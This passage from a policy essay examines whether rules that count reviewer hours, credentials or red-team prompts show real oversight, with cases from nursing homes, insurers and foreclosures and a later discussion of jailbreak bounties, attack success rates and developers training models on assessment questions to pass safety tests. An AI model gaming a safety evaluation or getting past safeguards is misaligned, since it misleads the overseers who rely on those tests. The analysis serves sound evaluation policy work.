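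Newer evidence comes from academic publishing, where reviewers can use AI to help write their reviews. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarizes an analysis of ICLR 2024, a large AI conference, which estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. These reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same papers, and receiving one was associated with a chance of acceptance 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points higher for borderline papers. The researchers inferred the use of AI from the reviews, so the link may not be causal. Still, the finding suggests that a conference could have a full set of signed reviews and yet have let AI influence its decisions on borderline papers.

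Planting errors tests more directly whether a reviewer is checking anything. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short AI-written briefs on companies' quarterly revenue, income and margins. Each draft contained either no defect or one planted wrong figure, such as another company's number or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up the correct figures, and a program scored the final brief. The paper states that its results are not direct evidence about people, but an employer could give human reviewers the same kind of test.

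European data-protection law already requires more than a signature when an automated decision significantly affects someone. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators insist that the reviewer have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. A company can document the authority in a job description, but someone has to examine the decisions to find out whether the reviewer used the knowledge.

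### Nursing homes on inspection day

Laws in other industries have required human time or human review, and their results are documented. Applying those results to AI training is an inference, because annotators and nurses do very different work.

US nursing homes in the federal Medicare program must have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day and a licensed nurse at all times. Health inspectors visit roughly once a year and check staffing as well as care. The government publishes star ratings that affect where patients go. Kaiser Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* reported that the staffing part of the rating used to depend on unverified figures that homes supplied for the two weeks before an inspection.

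Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, examined daily payroll data from 2017 to 2019 for more than 15,000 nursing homes. They compared staffing around each inspection with the same home's usual level, adjusting for the year, month and day of the week. On the peak day, nurses worked 8.0% more hours than usual, nursing assistants 3.4% more, and all staff combined 5.9% more. The day after the inspection ended, total hours fell to slightly below the usual level.

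The homes also changed the number of patients. On the peak days, admissions fell by 9%, and temporary discharges, in which a patient leaves and returns to a nursing home within two weeks, rose by 4%. Both changes raise the ratio of staff to patients without anyone working an extra shift. Federal rules require unannounced inspections, but homes sometimes guessed the date. The government has no reliable record of when each inspection began, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came before the inspectors arrived.

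These patterns came to light because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required nursing homes to submit daily payroll records. Kaiser Health News analyzed the first of these records and found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. A quarter of homes reported at least one day without a registered nurse in the last three months of 2017. Medicare objected that the old and new figures covered different periods and counted hours differently. But the Center for Public Integrity's *Analysis shows widespread discrepancies in staffing levels reported by nursing homes* found a similar gap using the homes' cost reports. More than 80% of homes listed more registered-nurse staffing on the public website than their cost reports implied, and over a quarter listed at least double.

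Some families had already noticed. Stan Hugo, a retired math teacher whose wife lived in a nursing home in Ithaca, New York, counted the aides on each visit and compared his count with the staffing log in the lobby. One Sunday he saw two aides for 40 residents, though the home had four stars out of five for staffing.

The inspections still gave useful information about quality. Chen and Dillender used patients' distance from better- and worse-rated homes to separate the effect of a home from the effect of the kind of patient it attracts. A stay in a home with an above-median inspection rating reduced the risk of death within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The relationship was stronger among homes that had added fewer staff hours for the inspection. So an inspection can rank homes fairly well even if it makes most of them look better than they are. A regulator that visited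 annotation firms might likewise learn which were better without learning whether any of them met the standard when no inspector was there.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer has to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how this worked at Cigna, which covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Software checked whether each test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor signed the rejection, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 rejections took ten seconds.

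Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 of them. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

The shortcut also made it worthwhile for Cigna to reject more small claims. A proper rejection could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to dispute them. The legal duty of review had worked partly by making rejections expensive, and bulk signing, at about a second per signature, removed that expense. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the system would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

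The investigation opens with Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, who received a vaguely worded rejection for a $350 blood test and suspected that the doctor who signed it had taken little care. An independent reviewer later found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. The rejection letter looked like any other, so the evidence of bulk signing came from internal spreadsheets and former employees.

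Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The figures do not measure how many of the 300,000 rejections were medically wrong. Some were presumably right, since the software flagged only claims that did not match the list.

### Foreclosure affidavits

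In 23 US states and jurisdictions, lenders generally have to go to court to foreclose on a home. An employee of the mortgage company often signs an affidavit swearing to personal knowledge of the debt, and a notary has to witness the signature. Courts routinely decide these cases without a trial, so they depend on someone having checked the figures.

*Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), found that the bank's employees routinely signed documents without looking at the supporting records. The bank evaluated its staff partly on volume. They signed 809,000 documents in two years, and the monthly total rose from 4,000 in November 2009 to more than 64,000 in April 2010. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. One former employee described going through stacks 12 to 18 inches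 high, and others admitted signing during unrelated meetings.

The bank had people check the signers' work, but they testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. A second reviewer in an annotation process could fail in the same way by checking only that the first reviewer's approval is in the right box.

"Robo-signing" became public in the summer of 2010, when employees of several mortgage companies had to answer questions under oath in disputed foreclosures. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* reports that four large companies then suspended foreclosures in 23 states. Three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, examined 14 companies and about 2,800 borrowers' files. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies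 and Practices* (2011) found that signers often had not checked the documents and that quality control was weak at all 14 companies.

The regulators learned about the signing mainly from the companies' self-assessments and from interviews with staff. But Bank of America restricted the HUD inspectors' access to employees, so the Justice Department had to compel testimony. Employees revealed only then that staff in India were verifying the sums owed.

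In the files that regulators reviewed, the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and only a limited number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead. The sample was small, and examiners did not check the full payment history of each loan. Still, it seems that many people swore to facts that were true but that they had not checked. Similarly, approving a correct safety label without reading it does no harm. Such neglect can last for years partly because the mistakes that would expose it are rare.

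### Where minimum staffing helped patients

Some rules that set a minimum input, such as nurses per patient, have worked. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) studied hospitals in Queensland, Australia, in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*. Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, studied a 1999 California law whose ratios took effect in 2004. Bowblis and Brunt (2024) found weaker results for California's nursing homes in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*.

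| Rule | Comparison | Change in staffing | Change for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland hospitals, 2016 | 27 hospitals under the rule and 28 outside it, before and two years after | Share of hospitals with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 83% to 58%, mostly because of hospitals under the rule | Odds of death within 30 days fell 11% under the rule, with no significant change elsewhere |
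| California hospitals, 2004 | Hospitals that started below the required ratio and those already above it | 58 more minutes of nursing per patient per day | Heart-attack patients' stays 5% shorter, with no change in readmissions or deaths in the hospital |
| California nursing homes, 2018 | Homes in neighboring states | 11 more minutes per resident per day (4.8%) | 3 of 13 quality measures improved |

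Queensland required one nurse for every four patients on day shifts, according to India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*. McHugh and colleagues found that each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, 7% lower odds of readmission, and stays about 3% shorter. The savings from fewer readmissions and shorter stays were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. The government did not choose the hospitals at random, and its health department helped fund the study, but the comparison covers almost half a million patients.

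California's nurse staffing law is a less clear success. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* found that the law improved ratios at hospitals that had fallen short, but found no evidence that it affected patient safety. Raja argues that such studies stopped too early, in 2006. Using data up to 2008, Raja found that the reduction in the length of heart-attack patients' stays grew from a statistically insignificant 2.6% in the first year to 6.9% after three years. Readmissions did not rise, so the hospitals do not seem to have sent people home too soon.

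The delay may have come from how hospitals complied. They hired younger nurses and more nurses with a lower license, who provided about 22 of the additional minutes. In effect, they bought a cheaper version of what the law counted. Raja attributes the later gains to nurses getting better with experience, which fits earlier research on nurses' tenure. The hospitals also cut their beds by 14%, although they had been running with spare capacity.

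The nursing-home rule added much less time, and only about 70% of homes met its separate minimum for nursing assistants. Of the three improvements, only the one in incontinence was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The other two met a looser 10% threshold, which one or two of 13 measures would be likely to meet by chance. Illinois tried paying for staff instead of requiring them, with bonuses of up to $38.68 per Medicaid resident per day. HealthDay's *Policy Incentivizing High Staffing of Nursing Homes May Improve Patient Health* (2026) reports a modest improvement in patients' health.

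### What a nurse on the ward adds

A nurse with time to spare does some good just by being on the ward, and staffing law counts something close to that. A reviewer who is logged in, however, contributes nothing until they read an item.

The hospital rules also limited each nurse's workload, whereas a rule that requires an approval for every item adds work without setting how many people must share it. A cap on items per reviewer would be closer to a nurse ratio. At the pace in *PERSONAJUDGE*, a reviewer could judge about 500 items in an eight-hour day, half the number in the 28.8-second example. A cap would give reviewers time to read, though some might spend that time on other things.

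Researchers in Queensland could link patients to death records, which hospitals could not improve by rearranging a shift schedule. Without those records, the government would have known only that staffing had risen. Cigna and Bank of America, by contrast, tracked how much their staff signed, and the figures went up as the checking got worse. Measuring outcomes doesn't explain why Queensland's nurse ratios worked, though, since the law counted nurses and not deaths.

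Nobody outside the company also sees an annotator's safety label or the approval attached to it, so no outsider can complain about a bad one. By contrast, Van Terheyden had a letter, homeowners could dispute an affidavit in court, and Hugo could count the aides in the dining room. If reviewers stop reading, the evidence will most likely come from click logs, a fresh check of the labels, or a former employee.

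## Reviewer credentials

A rule could also specify reviewers' qualifications. It might require a physician to approve every medical label, or treat a doctorate as one sign of competence, as the EU's code does for teams that evaluate models. An inspector can count doctorates as easily as hours. But a good reviewer needs knowledge of the field, skill at judging a model's answers, and effort during the review, and a credential is better evidence of some of these than of others.

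### What a degree is evidence of

A pharmacy degree is good evidence that someone knows pharmacology, because a university examined them on it for years, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge a chatbot's answers. A reviewer has to apply criteria that someone else wrote, notice what an answer leaves out and avoid being swayed by fluent writing, and students can learn a field without practicing any of this. The degree is no evidence that a reviewer put effort into a particular answer, because they earned it long before seeing that answer.

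When labels are poor, it is often hard to tell what the reviewers lacked. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well 900 chatbot answers supported users' agency. Individual workers agreed only weakly with the average of the others, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI model agreed more closely with the workers' average, at 0.58. The researchers examined cases where the model and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with the model. They suggested that the workers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on each answer. Requiring a degree would help only with the lack of knowledge.

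### Whether qualified people judge better

Whether requiring credentials helps depends partly on how they are established. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowdworkers 69.0%. Local students, for whom English was a second language, were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform had not made clear what expertise in "English language" meant. A rule that accepted self-declared expertise would not have improved accuracy here.

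Established experts do better than trainees. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that a carefully set-up language model was more accurate than linguists in training and about as accurate as a senior researcher. This implies that the senior researcher was also more accurate than the trainees, although the comparison included only one senior researcher.

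Experts may also lack a bias that other annotators share. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgments of conversations, using the same questions as crowdworkers. The crowdworkers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. The crowdworkers may all be too lenient, but the experts co-wrote the paper, and they warn against treating their own ratings as the truth.

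On easy material, expertise may add little. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how specialists, attentive non-specialists, crowdworkers and language models classified the same texts. Specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement among the attentive non-specialists followed a similar pattern. Neither education nor knowledge of the topic reliably predicted the quality of the crowdworkers' labels, though the sample was small.

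Reviewers with similar credentials can also agree much more on some tasks than on others. Every annotator in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) had a bachelor's degree and at least two years' experience. The share of items on which at least four annotators chose the same label ranged from 44.8% to 89.9% across seven tasks. The task with the least agreement had by far the longest instructions, at more than 27,000 characters.

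### How often physicians agree

HealthBench uses an AI model to grade chatbots' medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote, such as advising emergency care. To check the model's grading, physicians also decided whether a large set of answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time.

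Differences in how lenient individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Another 15.8% came from the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% from the case and physicians' reactions to it. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Clearer cases might help more, because missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Because these figures measure consistency, the 2.4% does not show that the physicians are equally good. Two physicians can be equally lenient while one of them makes far more mistakes.

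Physicians' agreement on a Japanese version of the test was also moderate. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians graded the same 911 items and agreed at 0.51 on the chance-corrected scale. A fairly small AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed at 0.70 with the final verdicts, which were set after the physicians' differences were adjudicated. That comparison favors the model somewhat, because an adjudicated verdict contains less random error than one physician's opinion. Still, a developer with such a model could be tempted to let it grade the items and pay a physician to sign the results.

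### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025, is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in Nature, the questions came from nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The reviewers all had graduate degrees in their fields.

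In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. One question asked how soon a single-dose ampule of medicine has to be used after opening in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials, so the ampule would have to be used immediately.

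The reviewers probably knew enough to catch many of these errors, but the procedure did not require enough effort. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues told reviewers that they did not have to fully verify a question's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

The selection process made matters worse. A question went to human reviewers only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer. This filter removes many sound questions but usually keeps those with a wrong official answer, because a model that answers them correctly is counted as failing. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempted submissions, of which about 13,000 reached reviewers. If 5% of the attempts (an invented figure) had a wrong official answer and all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 27% of the questions that reached reviewers.

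Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks, which found lower rates. They also argued that such disagreement is normal in expert-level datasets, especially on complex health questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole set using outside experts, AI models and internal adjudicators.

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | 29% had answers that conflicted with published research |
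| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | 27% passed unchanged, 46% needed revision and 28% remained uncertain |

The figure is 18% or 25%, depending on whether one expert can reject a question alone. Zhai and colleagues set a stricter standard and also revised ambiguous wording, missing information and faulty formatting, so their 46% is not the share of wrong answers. After the revision, eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

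### Having the credential without the expertise

A developer's records may list a qualified person while someone else does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts on annotation platforms, particularly Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI. Some account owners pass the identity checks themselves, then let another person do the tasks and split the pay.

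The reporters advertised for such workers under a false name. Victor, from Kenya, offered skills in math, chemistry and biology. He showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before, whose owner gave him half the pay. Mugo, also in Kenya, claimed to have a team that could work on math, physics and chemistry accounts, and complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his. These claims come from anonymous people in a market full of fraud. One seller took $100 from the reporters and never handed over the account. Outlier said that it verifies every contributor's identity and uses software to detect fraud.

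Nobody tested the quality of the work, and Victor may be a better chemist than the Canadian. But any credentials on the account would be the Canadian's, so an inspector who checked them would learn nothing about the person making the judgments.

Qualified people can also submit a machine's work as their own. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a retail expert whose job at the data company Mercor was to write tasks that AI models would fail. After managers cut the time allowed for each task from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to change a task so that they couldn't do it, and had another chatbot make the text sound more human. Her retail expertise was real, but the developer was no longer getting much of it. The doctors who signed Cigna's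 rejections in bulk likewise had the medical credentials the law required.

A dermatologist who reviews answers about heart disease would satisfy a rule that requires only a physician. Public reporting on annotation firms does not seem to document any case of specialists working outside their field in this way. It is also unclear how much harm this would do. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect on HealthBench labels when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded. They acknowledge that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

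### What only a specialist would notice

The ampule question also supports requiring credentials. A layperson would have no reason to doubt that an opened ampule stays usable for an hour, however carefully they read the answer. Omissions are even harder to notice, because someone who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous with kidney disease won't realize that a warning is missing. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, found that difficult cases often involved plausible answers that did not spell out when a patient needs emergency care or what limits apply to a medication.

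Search tools narrow this gap, as the improvement in the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment suggests, but a reviewer still has to suspect an error before looking it up. A credential requirement is also easy for a regulator to enforce. An inspector with no medical training can look up a physician in a public register in a minute, and a developer cannot meet the requirement by hiring whoever is available.

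That check makes sense only when the judgment requires specialist knowledge. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* included two medical tasks suited to general annotators, because the instructions defined the patterns to look for in the text. Requiring physicians for such work would cost more, would be unlikely to produce better labels, and could take physicians away from answers that only they can judge.

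### A degree or a test

A regulator could instead require reviewers to pass a test on the kind of answers they will judge, and to retake it every few months. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models, tested its annotators this way. If a candidate's score differed from the reference, a supervisor in the field read the candidate's comments to see how serious the difference was.

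*JudgmentBench* (2026) suggests a way to write the questions. Its researchers used a language model to produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers then scored or compared it. A test could have candidates rank such answers by quality, if experts first confirmed that the intended order was right.

A test of this kind measures both knowledge and judging skill, whereas a degree mainly measures knowledge, perhaps from decades ago. The test also works better than a degree requirement against rented accounts. If Victor has to take it before working on the Canadian's account, the result shows what Victor can do. The Canadian could take the test and then hand over the account, but frequent retests would make this less convenient.

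Short tests are easy to pass by luck. On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 80%, a reviewer who judges correctly 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing, or 56% if allowed three attempts with new questions. With 100 questions, the same reviewer has about a 2% chance on one attempt and 5% on three. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, which they are not. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the error variance came from individual test items, which is another reason to use many questions.

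But long tests need many reliable answers, and experts get answers wrong too. If 18% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect reviewer would score only about 82%, barely above the pass mark. Writing and checking new questions for every retest would also take much of the specialists' time, so developers would be tempted to reuse old ones. Candidates could then memorize the answers or pass them on.

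A developer that writes its own test, as China's general standard allows, can make it easy. Unless someone supervises the candidates, they can ask a chatbot for the answers, as the retail expert did with her tasks. They also know when they are being tested, so a reviewer may read every word during the test to keep the job, then skim afterward.

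## Red-team coverage

A rule can also count red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's faults. It could require a minimum number of testers, hours or prompts, or specify the risk categories and languages that the prompts must include. An inspector can check these against contracts and logs. But the regulator wants to know the coverage, which is the share of the model's relevant failure modes that the testing has examined. A developer can report 100,000 prompts without anyone knowing whether they covered half of those failure modes or a thousandth.

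### The missing denominator

Coverage is a fraction, and nobody can list everything that belongs in its denominator. A chatbot accepts any text, so testers can't list its inputs the way an elevator inspector can list every door, cable and brake. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, and many of the others would reveal the same fault, so there are far fewer ways to fail than prompts. But testers can't group prompts by the fault they reveal without already knowing the faults.

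Developers measure red-team coverage against a list of categories. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes tests with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 combinations. A developer that tries one prompt in each combination can truthfully report full coverage. Yet a model can fail in an unknown number of ways within a single combination, such as medical questions in Hindi, where failures include a wrong dose for a child, a missed sign of a stroke and a dangerous pair of drugs.

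A list made in advance also leaves out whatever its writers did not think of. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes finding such "unknown unknowns" as one of the main benefits of red-teaming.

### More prompts with the same coverage

Every count of red-team effort can rise while coverage stays almost the same:

| What a rule counts | An easy way to raise the count | What testing still misses |
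|---|---|---|
| Testers | Hire people with the same training, who try the same ideas | Faults that only someone with a different background would look for |
| Hours | Keep testing a weakness that the team already knows | Weaknesses elsewhere |
| Prompts | Change a name or a number in one question | Faults that the original question could not reveal |
| Risk categories | Ask one easy question in each | Harder cases in every category |
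| Languages | Translate the English prompts by machine | Slang, local politics and local scams |

Splitting works too. A tester who has a ten-message conversation with a chatbot can log it as one test or as ten prompts.

Repeating a question has some value because a chatbot can answer it differently each time. If it gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, one attempt will almost certainly miss the problem, while 300 attempts will reveal it about 95% of the time. Translated prompts can show that a model gives harmful answers more often in Hindi than in English. These tests measure how often a known type of failure occurs. A rule could reasonably require them but would have to count them separately from new questions.

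### 2,000 questions for 31 risks

China's general standard requires 90% of a chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 test questions to be acceptable. An answer is acceptable only if it is free of all 31 of the standard's risks. The assessor draws the questions at random from a bank, which the State Administration for Market Regulation says must hold at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern political content or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. It must also cover every language the service supports, though there is no minimum for any one language.

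The minimum for each risk prevents a developer from leaving one out, and the random draw prevents the developer from choosing the chatbot's best answers. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, a draw of 1,000 also measures the chatbot's performance on the whole bank to within about 1.3 percentage points.

However, the minimums add up to only 1,130 questions. The developer can put the other 870 in any category, including the ones its chatbot handles best. And because the pass mark applies to all the answers together, good results on one risk can make up for very poor results on another.

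Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to every question on nine of the 14 smaller risks, each of which has 20 questions, and makes no other mistakes. It fails 180 of the 2,000 questions in the bank, so a draw of 1,000 will contain about 90 of them. The limit is 100 unsafe answers, so the chatbot will pass about 95% of the time. The nine risks could include endangering someone's health, invading privacy and giving grossly inaccurate medical information.

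A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would need more questions. A risk with 20 questions in the bank contributes about ten to the draw. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time would still get at least nine out of ten right in 38% of draws.

The standard does stop a chatbot from passing by refusing every question. Developers also have to build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. The assessor draws at least 300 from each bank, and the chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A developer therefore can't meet both requirements just by making its chatbot refuse more questions. The second bank has to cover subjects such as gender, health, and Chinese history, culture and geography, but a chatbot could still refuse far too often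 on subjects outside the bank.

### Training on the test questions

The standard also suggests that developers build a bank of "safety risk test" questions, use it to optimize the model, and then test the model again. This bank has a different name from the assessment bank, but no clause requires the two to contain different questions. On a literal reading, a developer could train its chatbot on the same 2,000 questions it later samples for the assessment.

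Suppose a chatbot answers 20% of new questions unsafely, and its developer trains it on the assessment's whole question bank until it answers only 2% of those questions unsafely. The assessment will then find a failure rate of about 2%, while the rate on new questions may still be close to 20%. The training probably makes some answers to new questions safer too, but the assessment can't measure how many, even if every question in the bank is excellent and the assessor marks every answer correctly.

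Developers should train on the faults that testers find, since that is one of the main reasons to look for them. But it is a problem if they then use the same questions as proof of safety. One solution is to split the question bank at random before training and keep half of it for the assessment.

The standard requires the assessment bank to be updated at least once a month, which helps somewhat because a chatbot could not have trained on questions written after its training. But the clause doesn't say how many questions must be new, so one might be enough. A chatbot also could not have trained on questions that the authorities or an outside evaluator wrote and kept private. Whether any Chinese developer has trained on its assessment questions is unknown.

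Test questions can also end up in training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that material from several standard tests had been mixed into the training set, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of adversarial prompts written by AI models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If a model resisted the familiar attacker much better than the unfamiliar one, this would suggest that training had taught it to recognize the familiar attacker's habits.

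### Effort figures in system cards

Developers increasingly publish figures on how much red-teaming they have done. The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), and concern safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak gets past those safeguards on most or all cyberattack tasks.

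| Test | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, using an older model with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single requests within hours, and partial success on longer tasks |
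| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | 11 candidate jailbreaks, none of which Anthropic counted as a breach of its policy |
| 10a Labs on Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |

The amount of effort testers spent is a poor guide to what they found. Participants in the public bounty spent about 36 seconds on the average attempt, which suggests that many attempts were quick variations on earlier ones. The UK institute made progress in a few hours. The two results are compatible because the institute got answers to single requests, while bounty participants had to make the model complete whole tasks. The institute also warned that the time it spent did not measure how robust the safeguards were. A regulator that ranked tests by hours would still place the bounty far above the institute's test.

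Anthropic's description of the bounties' limits is at least as useful to a reader as the totals. Participants in both bounties had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks. Identity checks and the short schedule limited the number of attempts in the private bounty, the only one that used Fable 5 itself.

Zero successes are also hard to interpret. If the 2,000 private submissions had been independent random attacks, a reader could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of such attacks succeed. But the same people submit many variations on the same idea. If the submissions contained only 20 different ideas, the same reasoning could rule out only success rates above about 14%. The card does not report how many different ideas people tried. Even a low average success rate would be limited reassurance, since one universal jailbreak could be enough for an attacker.

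The number of successes also depends on who defines success. Anthropic's reviewers concluded that all 11 candidates from Trajectory Labs involved only requests that the company's policy allows. Six of the 11 produced no working attack, and one consisted of finding and fixing a flaw. In the other four, the testers obtained a working attack, but only by using a second, weaker model. The total is therefore 11, four or zero, depending on the definition. Anthropic explains its reasoning in some detail, but it made the final decision about its own product. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic similarly disputed a claimed jailbreak after Fable 5's launch.

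Machine effort makes totals even harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A cluster of 30,000 such chips could do that in about a day. If a law required at least 1,000 red-team hours and counted machine time, the same cluster could meet the minimum in two minutes.

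The effort figures show that these companies searched seriously for faults, and the descriptions of testers and methods help a reader judge how seriously. Neither shows what share of the faults the search could have found.

### When attack success rates are comparable

A regulator might prefer to require a result, such as a maximum attack success rate. That rate is usually the share of harmful goals that testers achieve, with each goal counted once however many attempts it took. Its denominator is clear, but it is the number of goals in the test rather than the number of ways the model can fail.

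Red-team results are best compared within a single test. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of a set of tasks against Claude Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The company later changed the tasks and upgraded the model that checks for false successes, so it reran the evaluation on Fable 5 and two other earlier models before comparing them with Fable 5.1. OpenAI also warns readers against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

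Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

Their main example of a failure of coherence is a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request and picked the most promising one to judge. For the second, they generated and judged a single answer. An attack that works with probability *p* on each independent attempt will work at least once in *K* attempts with probability

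$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt and about 98% with 392. The same weakness can therefore look negligible or almost certain to be exploited, depending on the number of attempts, and we cannot tell from the published figures which method is better.

A rule that sets a maximum attack success rate would have to specify the number of attempts, because otherwise each developer could choose its own. OpenAI handles this in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra by reporting results for different attack budgets. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

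Red-team prompts may not be valid tests of harmful behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak study, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The original study had reported jailbreak success rates of over 80% in that category for two OpenAI models, and had presented this as a failure of the company's safeguards. Conversely, a developer could fill a question bank with harmless questions to raise both its prompt count and its pass rate.

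Then someone has to judge the answers. Let *α* be the true share of harmful answers, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In the simplest case, the expected success rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

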